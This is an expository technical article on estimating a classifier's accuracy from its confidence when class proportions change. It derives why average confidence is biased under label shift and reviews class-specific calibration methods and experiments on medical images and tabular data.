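# Estimating a classifier's accuracy from its confidence when class proportions change

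## The problem and the terms needed to state it

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. For example, it may label a chest X-ray "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", or an email "spam" or "not spam". Its accuracy is the share of inputs it assigns to the right class. Anyone can measure accuracy by counting the correct assignments on labelled examples, which are inputs whose true class is on record. Once a classifier is in use, most new inputs arrive without labels, and they may come from a different population than the test inputs. Classifier accuracy prediction is the task of estimating accuracy on these new inputs without their labels.

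The standard example comes from medical diagnosis. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) imagine a clinic that trains a pneumonia detector in August, on a year of X-rays in which 0.1% of the patients have pneumonia. The detector flags about 0.1% of patients for several months, then 5% in January. The detector has not changed, so the patients must have, and the clinic wants to know how common pneumonia now is and whether the detector is still accurate. The real rate may well be higher than 5%, because a model trained when the disease was rare tends to classify doubtful X-rays as "no pneumonia".

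In the general task, we have a fixed classifier f, labelled validation data from a source distribution P, and unlabelled data from a target distribution Q. We want to estimate the probability under Q that f's prediction is correct. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) makes explicit that improving performance on the target is not the goal. *LEAP* (Volpi, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2025) gives the example of an epidemiologist who must pick, from a pool of trained classifiers, the one most likely to do well on the population at hand. Accuracy could be measured directly with new labels from the target, but labels take time and money to collect, and they go out of date if the population keeps changing.

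### Confidence and calibration

A neural-network classifier usually produces more than a bare class. It computes a score z_k for each class k, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

softmax(z)_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Softmax converts scores of 2, 1 and 0 into 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier predicts the class with the largest value, and that value, here 0.67, is its confidence. Average confidence is the mean confidence over the target data. Four inputs with confidences 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 have an average confidence of 0.75, so someone who takes this as an accuracy estimate expects three in four predictions to be right. The appeal of this estimate is that it needs no labels.

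It gives the right answer if the classifier is calibrated. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain the idea with 100 predictions that each have confidence 0.8: 80 of them should be correct. In symbols, with ŷ for the predicted class and y for the true one,

P(ŷ = y | confidence = c) = c for every c.

Averaging both sides over all the confidence values that occur gives the accuracy on the left and the average confidence on the right. A calibrated classifier's accuracy therefore equals its average confidence on the distribution for which calibration holds.

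Calibration holds only relative to a particular distribution, because it describes long-run frequencies over many predictions rather than any single prediction. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, reproduce a table of weather forecasts from 1920 in which rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts that had put its chance between 40% and 49%. That is 53%, so those forecasts were slightly too low. In another climate, rain would follow the same forecasts at a different frequency. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, notes that a classifier calibrated on its source distribution is unlikely to stay calibrated on another. In particular, a change in class proportions generally makes average confidence differ from accuracy, even when calibration on the source was perfect.

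The definition above is also weak because it concerns only the top class and pools all predictions that share a confidence level. Suppose that, of the 100 predictions at 0.8, 50 are "sick" and 45 of those are right, while 50 are "healthy" and 35 of those are right. In total, 80 are right, as the definition requires, but accuracy is 90% for "sick" and 70% for "healthy". Silva Filho and colleagues call this weaker property confidence calibration and contrast it with a requirement on the whole vector of probabilities. For example, among flowers to which a classifier gives 70%, 10% and 20% for three species of iris, the species should occur in those proportions.

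Real networks have not always met even the weak version on their own source data. Guo and colleagues found that the image networks of 2017 were overconfident, with average confidence well above accuracy. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reported that some later families of networks were both highly accurate and well calibrated. When calibration is poor, developers can adjust the confidences after training using held-out source data, so miscalibration on the source is a separate problem from a change of population, and easier to solve.

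### Confusion matrix, recall and precision

A confusion matrix is a table that counts cases by predicted and true class. The one below uses an example from *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023), in which a classifier labels medical images as malignant or benign. The entries are counts per 100 images, so dividing them by 100 gives joint frequencies.

| True class | Source: predicted malignant | Source: predicted benign | Target: predicted malignant | Target: predicted benign |
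|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant | 40 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Benign | 5 | 45 | 9 | 81 |

A class's prior is its share of a population, written p_j for class j in the source and q_j in the target. Here the prior of "malignant" falls from 0.5 in the source to 0.1 in the target, so the prior ratio q_j / p_j is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 for malignant images and 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 for benign ones.

Recall, written r_j, is the share of items of true class j that the classifier labels j, and is read along a row. For malignant images it is 40 / 50 = 0.80 in the source and 8 / 10 = 0.80 in the target, and for benign images it is 0.90 in both. Precision is the share of items predicted as class j that truly belong to j, and is read down a column. For malignant predictions it is 40 / 45 = 0.89 in the source and 8 / 17 = 0.47 in the target. In medicine, the recall of the diseased class is called sensitivity, the recall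 of the healthy class is called specificity, and the precision of a positive result is called positive predictive value.

Accuracy, the sum of the diagonal cells divided by the total, rises from 85% in the source to 89% in the target because the classifier is more often right on benign images and there are now more of them. The Matthews correlation coefficient, a score that combines all four cells, falls from 0.70 to 0.56. Both changes come entirely from the new class proportions, since the classifier's error rate on each class is the same as before.

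Precision can change much more than this. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026) cites an example about rapid COVID-19 tests published by Germany's public health institute. With a sensitivity (recall) of 80% and a specificity of 98%, a positive result is right 81.6% of the time when one person in ten is infected, but only 2.0% of the time when five in 10,000 are. Hefter and colleagues gave 86 physicians and students eight such problems, and between 65% and 93% of the answers were wrong, depending on the problem. A classic error is to mistake a test's recall for its precision.

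### Two ways for a population to change

Probability theory allows two ways of splitting a joint distribution of inputs x and labels y:

P(x, y) = P(y) P(x|y) = P(x) P(y|x)

A joint distribution P(x, y) can always be factored as either P(y) P(x|y) or P(x) P(y|x). The two factorizations suggest different assumptions about what might stay fixed when the population changes from P to Q. Under label shift, also called prior probability shift, P(x|y) stays fixed and the class priors change, so Q(x, y) = Q(y) P(x|y). Under covariate shift, P(y|x) stays fixed and the distribution of inputs changes, so Q(x, y) = Q(x) P(y|x). *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) lists concept shift as a third type, in which both P(x|y) and P(y|x) change.

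Lipton and colleagues show how far label shift and covariate shift can differ, using a pneumonia detector whose only feature is a cough. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of pneumonia patients cough and 10% of other patients do. If 1% of patients have pneumonia, the chance that a coughing patient has it is 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.099), or about 7%. If an epidemic raises the share to 20%, the chance is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.08), or about 67%. This is label shift, because the rate of coughing within each group is unchanged, yet P(y|x) has risen about ninefold. Covariate shift assumes that P(y|x) stays fixed, so under that assumption the estimate would have remained at 7%.

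Whether label shift or covariate shift is the better assumption depends largely on whether the label causes the input or the input causes the label. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) starts from the idea that the distribution of a cause carries no information about the process that turns the cause into its effect, so a change in one is no reason to expect a change in the other. P(effect | cause) therefore tends to stay fixed when the distribution of the cause changes. In anti-causal prediction, the label is the cause and the input is the effect, as when a disease produces symptoms or a writer's intention to write a 7 produces the image. The stable part is then P(x|y), and a change in the priors is label shift. In causal prediction, the input is the cause, the stable part is P(y|x), and a change in the distribution of inputs is covariate shift. Volpi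 and colleagues point out that predicting a disease can be either kind of problem. Predicting it from age, smoking and high cholesterol is causal, while predicting the same disease from abdominal pain, nausea and itching is anti-causal.

The causal direction between image and label is not always clear. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) propose asking whether the label would have been different if someone had digitally edited the image beforehand. Editing a photograph of a skin lesion would not change a label that came from a biopsy, so that task is anti-causal, but it would change a label that a doctor assigned by looking at the photograph, so that task is causal. The direction is harder to determine for labels from radiology reports, because the radiologist may have relied on blood tests as well as the image. Castro and colleagues accept that there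 may be no single correct answer and ask researchers to state which direction they assume.

Label shift also arises when developers choose the class proportions of the training data. Lipton and colleagues note that vision systems commonly learn from balanced classes, which real tasks rarely have. The label shift and covariate shift assumptions can both hold. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes a degenerate case in which each input can belong to only one class, so P(y|x) is always 0 or 1 and does not change with the class proportions.

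### What label shift leaves alone

In the table of malignant and benign images the recalls stayed put while the precisions moved. This follows from label shift in one step. Take any fixed function f of the input and any value v that it can take. Then

Q(f(x) = v | y) = Σ Q(x|y) = Σ P(x|y) = P(f(x) = v | y),

where both sums run over the inputs x with f(x) = v (for continuous inputs, read integrals). The middle equality is the label-shift assumption and the rest is bookkeeping. Lipton and colleagues state the result for the predicted class, and Moreo extends it to the classifier's probabilities. Nothing in the argument requires f to be accurate or calibrated. All that matters is that f depends on the label only through the input.

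When f(x) is the predicted class, the result covers every rate within a true class, the recalls among them. Precision conditions the other way round, on the prediction, and the priors enter its formula directly:

precision for class j = q_j r_j / Σ_k q_k P(ŷ = j | y = k)

For the malignant class in the target, this gives (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.08 / 0.17 = 0.47, as in the table. Accuracy also depends on the priors. It is Σ_j q_j r_j, the average of the recalls weighted by how common each class is, which here is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.89. Under label shift, the recalls can be estimated from labelled source data, so only the target priors are unknown.

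Medical statisticians routinely treat recalls as constants, but *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* acknowledges that study design and the make-up of the population can cause sensitivity and specificity to vary with prevalence. For example, if an outbreak sends people to the clinic earlier, with milder pneumonia, the X-rays of the sick no longer look as they did in August. P(x|y) has then changed, and the recalls will probably change too.

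### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Even if the clinic knew the source distribution and the distribution of target inputs exactly, it could not determine the target accuracy from them alone. Accuracy would be 100% if every target input had the label the classifier predicts, and zero if every input had some other label, and the unlabelled data fit both cases equally well.

Garg and colleagues formalize this as a theorem. If the classifier can be any function, its target accuracy is identifiable, meaning it can be computed from P(x, y) and Q(x), if and only if those two distributions and the assumptions about the shift determine a single Q(y|x). The "if" direction is immediate because Q(x) and Q(y|x) determine every classifier's accuracy. For the "only if" direction, suppose there are two classes, 0 and 1, and two candidates for Q(y|x) that both fit. A classifier can predict 0 wherever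 the first candidate makes class 1 more likely than the second does, and 1 wherever it makes class 1 less likely. Wherever the candidates disagree, this classifier is wrong more often under the first than under the second. Its accuracy therefore has two possible values that the data cannot distinguish.

The proof chooses its classifier, whereas a practitioner has one particular classifier and cares about no other. But Garg and colleagues also give an example that needs no specially built classifier. The source inputs are a mixture of two bell curves, one for each class, with class 0 making up a share α. The target inputs are a mixture of the same two curves, but the first has a different share, β. Label shift can explain the change if the prior of class 0 went from α to β. Covariate shift can explain it equally well if the distribution of inputs changed but each input kept its old label probabilities.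 The two explanations generally imply different error rates. For example, a classifier that always predicts class 0 has an error equal to the share of class 1. Under label shift that share is 1 − β. Under covariate shift it lies somewhere between 1 − α and 1 − β, because the curves overlap and each input keeps its old label probabilities. Which explanation gives the higher error depends on the classifier, and for some classifiers the two errors are equal. Where they differ, any method that gets one case right must get the other wrong. The clinic faces the same ambiguity in January. It may have more patients with pneumonia, or more patients whose X-rays resemble pneumonia, each with the same chance of disease as a patient with the same X-ray in August.

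Collecting more unlabelled X-rays would not help, because even an unlimited number would only improve the estimate of Q(x) and would leave the hidden labels as uncertain as before. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves a parallel result for classifiers that return a set of plausible labels instead of one. An assumption such as label shift helps because it rules out some target distributions that would otherwise fit the observations.

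Unlabelled data can sometimes refute the assumption of label shift. Under label shift, the distribution of target inputs must be a mixture of the source's class distributions, so if no mixture fits, the assumption is false. A good fit is much weaker evidence for label shift, because covariate shift allows any distribution of inputs within the range the source covers, including these mixtures. Justifying the assumption therefore requires knowledge of how the data arose, so Volpi and colleagues restrict their method to anti-causal problems in which they have reason to expect label shift.

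## Why average confidence fails when class priors change

Even if the clinic has good reason to assume label shift and its pneumonia detector was perfectly calibrated on the August data, the detector's average confidence on the January X-rays can be far from its accuracy. An exact formula gives the error from the old and new class priors and two numbers per class that can be measured on labelled source data.

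### The size of the error

Let m_j be the classifier's mean confidence on items of true class j. Confidence is a fixed function of the input, so label shift leaves its distribution within each true class unchanged, just as it leaves the recalls unchanged. The source and the target therefore share the same m_j and r_j, and only the weights on the classes differ:

target accuracy = Σ_j q_j r_j

target average confidence = Σ_j q_j m_j

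Average confidence exceeds accuracy by Σ_j q_j (m_j − r_j). The quantity m_j − r_j is the confidence gap of class j, which is positive if the classifier is overconfident on items of that class and negative if it is underconfident.

Calibration on the source makes average confidence equal to accuracy there, so

Σ_j p_j (m_j − r_j) = 0

This equation constrains only a weighted average of the gaps. A classifier can be very overconfident on one class and still satisfy it, as long as underconfidence on another class makes up the difference at the source priors. Subtracting the equation from the error gives the bias of average confidence under label shift:

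bias = Σ_j (q_j − p_j)(m_j − r_j)

Each class contributes to the bias the change in its prior multiplied by its gap. With two classes, calibration means that one gap determines the other, so the formula reduces to (q_1 − p_1)(m_1 − r_1) / (1 − p_1). The bias is then zero only if the priors have not changed or if both gaps are zero. The gaps are zero, for instance, if the classifier is right on 80% of each class and always has a confidence of 0.8. Its accuracy and average confidence are then both 80%, whatever the priors are.

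With three or more classes, the contributions can also cancel. Suppose the source priors are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, and the gaps are +0.1, +0.1 and −0.1. If the first class grows and the second shrinks by the same amount, the bias stays at zero. If the first class grows by 20 percentage points and the third shrinks by 20, the bias is 0.2 × 0.1 + (−0.2) × (−0.1) = 0.04, or four percentage points.

### A classifier with two scores

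In the two-score example, a classifier gives a high score to 90% of positives and 30% of negatives, and a low score to the rest. Half of the source items are positive, so among 100 source items, 45 positives and 15 negatives get a high score, and 5 positives and 35 negatives get a low one. The calibrated probability of "positive" is 45 / 60 = 0.75 for a high score and 5 / 40 = 0.125 for a low score. The classifier labels high-scoring items positive, with confidence 0.75, and low-scoring items negative, with confidence 1 − 0.125 = 0.875.

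On the source, 45 + 35 = 80 of the 100 labels are right. Average confidence is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.875 = 0.80, which is also correct. Within each true class, however, confidence and recall differ:

| True class | Recall r_j | Mean confidence m_j | Gap m_j − r_j |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.90 | 0.7625 | −0.1375 |
| Negative | 0.70 | 0.8375 | +0.1375 |

For example, mean confidence on positives is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.875 = 0.7625. Poor training has nothing to do with these gaps, because both probabilities are exactly right for the source. The gaps cancel when the classes are equally common, and label shift upsets the balance:

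| Positives in target | High scores in target | Accuracy | Average confidence | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36% | 0.72 | 0.83 | +0.11 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 90% | 84% | 0.88 | 0.77 | −0.11 |

The formula gives the same errors. With 10% positives, the bias is (0.1 − 0.5) × (−0.1375) + (0.9 − 0.5) × 0.1375 = 0.11.

In both shifted cases, average confidence is off by 0.11, while keeping the source accuracy of 0.80 as the estimate would be off by only 0.08. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, require at minimum that a usable estimator's mean absolute error be smaller than the actual change in accuracy. Average confidence fails that requirement here. But source accuracy is not a safe substitute, because Volpi, Moreo and Sebastiani (2025), in *Transductive Model Selection under Prior Probability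 Shift*, prove that with two classes it stays correct under label shift only if the two recalls are equal.

Average confidence can also rank classifiers in the wrong order. Suppose a second classifier has the first one's recalls swapped, with 0.70 on positives and 0.90 on negatives, so that both have an accuracy of 0.80 on the source. When only 10% of the target items are positive, the first has an accuracy of 0.72 and an average confidence of 0.83, while the second has an accuracy of 0.88 and an average confidence of 0.77. Someone who picked the classifier with the higher average confidence would get the one that makes more than twice as many errors.

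### Why the estimate moves the wrong way

In the two-score example, accuracy falls when negatives become more common because the classifier is right on only 70% of them. Average confidence rises because more examples get low scores, and the classifier is more confident about those. Confidence and accuracy can move in opposite directions because confidence reflects precision on the source, while accuracy under label shift depends on recall. Few positives get a low score, so a "negative" prediction was usually right on the source, even though the classifier labeled 30% of negatives as positive.

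This happens with every two-score classifier that is calibrated on equally common classes, is better than chance and has unequal recalls. Write c_1 and c_0 for the confidence of positive and negative predictions, and r_1 and r_0 for the two recalls. As the share of positives rises, accuracy changes at the rate r_1 − r_0, while average confidence changes at the rate

m_1 − m_0 = (r_1 + r_0 − 1)(c_1 − c_0)

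The first factor is positive for any classifier that is better than chance. With equally common classes, c_1 = r_1 / (r_1 + 1 − r_0) and c_0 = r_0 / (r_0 + 1 − r_1), so c_1 is below c_0 whenever r_1 is above r_0. The classifier mislabels fewer items from the class with the higher recall, which makes the other label more reliable. Average confidence and accuracy therefore always move in opposite directions.

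The malignant and benign images discussed earlier are another example. Accuracy rose from 85% to 89% when the share of malignant images fell from one half to one tenth. If the classifier's confidence in each label had equalled that label's precision on the source (0.89 for "malignant" and 0.82 for "benign"), its average confidence would have fallen from 85% to 83%.

When one class is rare in the source, the estimate can move in the right direction and still be badly wrong. For example, a detector that correctly identifies 90% of sick patients and 95% of healthy ones is 94.5% accurate where 10% of patients are sick. If it is calibrated there and then used where half the patients are sick, its accuracy falls by two percentage points, to 92.5%, but its average confidence falls by eleven, to 83.6%. A clinic that relied on average confidence might withdraw a detector that was working almost as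 well as before.

### Subtracting the source gap

An obvious repair is to measure how far average confidence is from accuracy on the validation data and subtract that amount from the target estimate. This is the simplest form of a method known as difference of confidences. Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025), in *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, write it as

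estimated accuracy = source accuracy − (source average confidence − target average confidence)

In the two-score example, source accuracy and source average confidence are both 0.80, so there is no gap to subtract and the estimates remain 0.83 and 0.77.

If a classifier is miscalibrated on the source, the error of plain average confidence is Σ_j q_j (m_j − r_j). Subtracting the source error, Σ_j p_j (m_j − r_j), removes the part due to source miscalibration but leaves Σ_j (q_j − p_j)(m_j − r_j), which is the bias formula again. This remaining error grows with the change in priors, so a single fixed correction cannot remove it.

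### The proof in favour of average confidence

Kivimäki and colleagues prove that if a classifier is calibrated, its average confidence is an unbiased and consistent estimator of its accuracy. Unbiased means the estimate is right on average over repeated samples, and consistent means it converges to the true accuracy as the sample grows.

If a classifier is calibrated on the target data, its expected confidence there equals its accuracy, so its mean confidence on a sample is an unbiased estimate of that accuracy. The estimate is also consistent, because its variance is at most 1 / (4n) for n independent items, which shrinks to zero as n grows. For a batch of 500 predictions, the standard deviation is at most 2.2 percentage points.

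Calibration also gives a range for the accuracy of a particular batch. Each prediction is like an independent toss of a biased coin whose chance of success is the confidence. Because these chances differ between predictions, the number of correct predictions follows a Poisson binomial distribution. Kivimäki and colleagues compute 95% confidence intervals from this distribution.

The proof requires the classifier to be calibrated on the target distribution, but validation data can only show that it is calibrated on the source, which does not guarantee calibration on the target under label shift. In the two-score example, if 10 of 100 target items are positive, 9 positives and 27 negatives get a high score. A "positive" label is therefore right 25% of the time, though its confidence is still 0.75. The other 1 positive and 63 negatives get a low score, so a "negative" label is right 98% of the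 time, though its confidence is still 0.875. Confidence overestimates the number of correct labels by 18 among the high scores and underestimates it by 7 among the low scores, for a net error of 11 percentage points.

More data would not correct this error. The estimate would converge to 83%, and the confidence interval would narrow around that value, although the true accuracy is 72%. With 500 items and those score frequencies, the 95% interval runs from about 80% to 86%.

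*Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (2023) estimates calibration error on the target by reweighting the labelled source examples to match the target's class proportions. This requires estimates of those proportions, which also give accuracy directly as Σ_j q_j r_j, where q_j is the target proportion of class j and r_j is the classifier's recall on that class.

### When average confidence is right

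Kivimäki and colleagues limit their study to covariate shift, where the proof is more likely to apply. Suppose again that 36% of target items get a high score, but that P(y|x) has stayed fixed and each score still corresponds to the same probability of a positive. A "positive" label is then right 75% of the time and a "negative" label 87.5% of the time, so accuracy is 0.36 × 0.75 + 0.64 × 0.875 = 0.83, which equals the average confidence.

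The classifier gives 36% high scores and 64% low ones under both kinds of shift, but its accuracy is 83% under covariate shift and 72% under label shift. Estimating accuracy from these scores therefore requires an assumption about the kind of shift. Using average confidence in effect assumes that the source probabilities still hold. The same assumption affects estimates of how common a class is. Moreo notes that averaging a well-calibrated classifier's probabilities gives accurate class shares under covariate shift. In the two-score example, that average is 0.36 × 0.75 + 0.64 × 0.125 = 0.35, which is correct under covariate shift but far too high under label shift, where only 10% of the items are positive.

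Covariate shift and source calibration are not enough for the proof. Inputs with different chances of being positive can get the same score, which is then calibrated only for the source's mix of those inputs. If the mix changes, calibration can fail even though P(y|x) has not changed for any input. Calibration is guaranteed to hold after the shift if the classifier's probabilities match P(y|x) for every input.

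### What the experiments found

Kivimäki and colleagues first tested average confidence on artificial data that met the assumption by construction. They drew confidence scores at random and marked each prediction correct with a probability equal to its score. By changing the mix of scores, they lowered accuracy in small steps from 89.7% to 83.8%, with 1,000 trials at each step. In batches of 100 and 500 predictions, average confidence followed the true accuracy on average. In a further 10,000 trials for each batch size, the 95% intervals contained the true batch accuracy about as often as they should. These tests confirm the mathematics but cannot show how often real classifiers meet the assumption.

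Their second experiment tested seven classifiers under covariate shift. The data were points in a plane with two classes. In one version, the probability of each class depended on the distance from a straight line, and in the other on the distance from a circle. Some clusters of points were easy to classify and others hard. The researchers trained the classifiers on 100,000 points, 20% of them hard, and used another 25,000 to calibrate the scores. They then raised the share of hard points in the test data to 40%, 50% and 60%, kept P(y|x) fixed, and ran 1,000 trials at each level with batches of 500.

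The table gives the mean absolute error over all classifiers and levels, in percentage points. Average thresholded confidence, which Garg and colleagues proposed, sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source items above it equals the source accuracy. Its estimate of target accuracy is the share of target items above that threshold.

| Method | Line, raw scores | Line, calibrated | Circle, raw scores | Circle, calibrated |
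|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 2.4 | 1.3 | 6.1 | 4.2 |
| Average confidence minus source gap | 3.2 | 1.6 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 6.6 | 4.9 | 8.6 | 12.6 |

An error of 1.3 points is close to the best possible, since chance alone moves the accuracy of a batch of 500 by about one point. The error of calibrated average confidence correlated with the calibration error in the test data at 0.98 for the line and 0.99 for the circle. Average confidence did at least as well as the more elaborate methods as long as the scores stayed calibrated.

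The higher average for the circle comes almost entirely from two simple classifiers, naive Bayes and logistic regression. In this version, the extra hard points also raised the share of positives from 19.9% to 48.2%. Logistic regression, which can only separate classes with a straight line, did very differently from XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. The errors below are for average confidence with raw scores:

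| Positives in test data | Logistic regression: accuracy | Logistic regression: error | XGBoost: accuracy | XGBoost: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19.9% | 80.1% | 1.4 | 92.0% | 0.9 |
| 34.2% | 65.8% | 14.3 | 89.8% | 1.0 |
| 40.6% | 59.4% | 20.8 | 88.4% | 1.0 |
| 48.2% | 51.8% | 28.2 | 87.0% | 1.0 |

Logistic regression's accuracy equalled the share of negatives at every step, as it would if the classifier labelled every point negative. Its average confidence stayed at about 80%, which matched its accuracy only for the original class mix. Calibrating the scores on source data first helped little, and the estimate was still off by 26.8 points at the last step.

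The bias formula accounts for these errors almost exactly. A classifier that always answers "negative" has a recall of 0 on positives and 1 on negatives. If its confidence is always 0.8, the gaps between confidence and recall are +0.8 on positives and −0.2 on negatives, so the bias equals the rise in the share of positives, which is 14.4, 20.8 and 28.3 points. The formula works here even though the shift is not label shift, because this classifier's recalls and confidences do not depend on which inputs a class contains.

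Average confidence remained accurate for XGBoost under the same rise in positives. XGBoost could fit the circle, so its scores stayed close to P(y|x), which had not changed. Average confidence therefore stays accurate when covariate shift changes the class proportions, provided the classifier has learned the right probability for each input.

### Medical images and other real data

Flühmann and colleagues tested average confidence under label shift on chest X-rays. Their classifier looked for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), which was present in 38% of the images. They drew test sets of 1,000 images with between 5% and 95% positives, 50 sets at each level, always taking the images within each class from the same pool so that only the class proportions changed. Average confidence was accurate only where the calibration error happened to be low. Subtracting the source gap gave an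 estimate very close to the true accuracy at the original 38%, but the estimate drifted away from it as the proportion changed in either direction, which the bias formula predicts.

In real data, the type of shift is usually unknown. In *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence*, Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2025) trained XGBoost classifiers on eight tabular datasets and compared estimated with true accuracy before and after a shift, across 1,000 batches of 500. The correlation between calibration error and the error in estimated accuracy was 0.96. The size of the change in priors did not reliably predict the error in average confidence. In data on American colleges, the share of positives rose from 12.7% to 31.1%, and average confidence was off by 0.05 percentage points. In data from ASSISTments, an online tutoring platform, the share fell from 69.5%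 to 43.7%, and average confidence was off by 31.6 percentage points.

Label shift cannot explain the ASSISTments failure. Before the shift, the classifier's accuracy was 94.2% and its recall on positives was 98.7%, which implies a recall of about 84% on negatives. If both recalls had stayed fixed, accuracy at the new priors would have been about 90%. It was 58.6%, because recall on negatives had fallen to about 27%. The inputs within that class must have changed, so knowing the new priors exactly would not have been enough to estimate the accuracy. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) recommends labelling a small sample of the target data to check the relation between confidence and correctness when it may have changed this much.

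## Calibrating confidence separately for each predicted class

A classifier can be overconfident when it predicts one class and underconfident when it predicts another, but subtracting one source gap from every confidence corrects all predictions by the same amount. *Estimating Model Performance under Domain Shifts with Class-Specific Confidence Scores* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2022) therefore fits a separate correction for each predicted class. This often improves accuracy estimates when the images change and the class proportions do not. It is unreliable under label shift because it assumes that each class's precision is the same on the target as on the source, and label shift changes precision.

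### The bias from imbalanced training

Li and colleagues study networks trained on imbalanced data, where some classes have far more examples than others. Such a network often mistakes a rare class for a common one but seldom does the reverse. It tends to be overconfident when it predicts a common class and underconfident when it predicts a rare one.

Suppose that a network labels 100 validation items. It calls 80 of them "common" and gets 64 right, and it calls 20 "rare" and gets 18 right. Its accuracy is 0.82, but its average confidence is 0.90. Lowering every confidence by 0.08 makes the two averages agree:

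| Predicted class | Accuracy | Confidence | After one shared correction | After separate corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Rare | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.90 |

The shared correction lowers the confidence of "rare" predictions, which was already too low. This makes the accuracy estimate wrong when the mix of predictions changes. If the network calls half of the new items "rare", and each label is right as often as before, its accuracy is 0.85. The shared correction gives an estimate of 0.745, while separate corrections give 0.85.

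Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, call a classifier top-label calibrated if, within each predicted class, its confidence matches its accuracy at every confidence level. They argue that ordinary confidence calibration, which pools the classes, is hard for decision-makers to interpret. Li and colleagues use a weaker condition than top-label calibration, requiring only that the average confidence for each predicted class match the accuracy for that class.

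### One parameter per predicted class

Li and colleagues adapt three existing methods. The first is temperature scaling, which divides all the class scores by a number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give a confidence of 0.67 when T is 1 and 0.51 when T is 2. A higher temperature lowers the confidence but leaves the predicted class unchanged. In the ordinary version, one T makes average confidence equal accuracy on the validation data. The class-specific version has a temperature T_j for each class j, chosen so that

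mean confidence among validation items predicted as j = share of those items that truly belong to j

For each target item, the method recomputes the confidence using the temperature of the predicted class. It then averages these confidences to estimate accuracy.

Difference of confidences becomes class-specific in the same way. For each class j, the method computes an offset d_j, the mean confidence minus the accuracy among validation items predicted as j, and subtracts it from the confidence of every target item predicted as j. For average thresholded confidence, each class gets its own threshold t_j, set so that among validation items predicted as j, the share with confidence above t_j equals the accuracy. Li and colleagues also test a combination that applies temperatures and then thresholds.

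All of these estimates have the form

estimated accuracy = Σ_j s_j a_j

where s_j is the share of target items predicted as j (the pseudo-label distribution) and a_j is an estimate of the precision for class j in the target. With offsets, a_j is the source precision plus any change in mean confidence among items predicted as j. If that mean has not changed, the method simply reuses the source precision.

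An older alternative, vector scaling, also has separate parameters for each class, but it can change which class the network predicts. Its parameters are fitted to overall performance, so the confidence for each predicted class may not match the accuracy for that class.

### Tests on changed images

Li and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, after removing training images until the most common class had 100 times as many as the rarest. They estimated its accuracy on test images altered by 95 corruptions, such as blur and noise. They trained a second network to sort skin lesions into seven classes on 70% of the HAM10000 dataset and tested it on six collections from other institutions. The table gives the mean absolute error of the accuracy estimates in percentage points.

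| Method | CIFAR-10, one parameter | CIFAR-10, one per class | Skin lesions, one parameter | Skin lesions, one per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 5.7 | 5.5 | 12.1 | 11.9 |
| Difference of confidences | 10.8 | 9.4 | 15.3 | 14.7 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 4.6 | 2.8 | 7.1 | 5.8 |
| Temperature, then threshold | 5.3 | 2.7 | 7.3 | 5.9 |

On CIFAR-10, every improvement except the one for temperature scaling was statistically significant. Vector scaling did better there than class-specific temperatures, with an error of 3.8, but it did worse on the skin lesions, with an error of 13.6.

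The evidence from skin lesions is weaker. The 18% improvement that Li and colleagues report in their abstract is the fall from 7.1 to 5.8, which was not statistically significant. The only significant gain on these collections was 0.6 points, for difference of confidences. Ordinary moles make up 67% of HAM10000, 34% of one test collection and 99% of another, and the images also come from different institutions. The results therefore cannot separate the effect of new class priors from that of new images.

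*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, by Li and several of the same co-authors, turns the approach into a software tool called MOVAL. The tool can use confidence scores other than the largest softmax probability and average several calibrated estimates into an ensemble. Across 197 shifts in three classification tasks, class-specific parameters reduced the mean absolute error from 6.64 to 5.81 points. They again helped thresholds more than temperatures, reducing the error from 4.38 to 3.50 for thresholds and from 7.33 to 7.06 for temperatures. The ensemble had an error of 3.09, compared with 4.86 for the best existing method.

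Of the 197 shifts, 190 are corruptions of CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 with the same class proportions as the validation data. The other seven are skin lesion datasets, where the average error fell from about 10.1 to 9.2. The headline result therefore provides little evidence about label shift.

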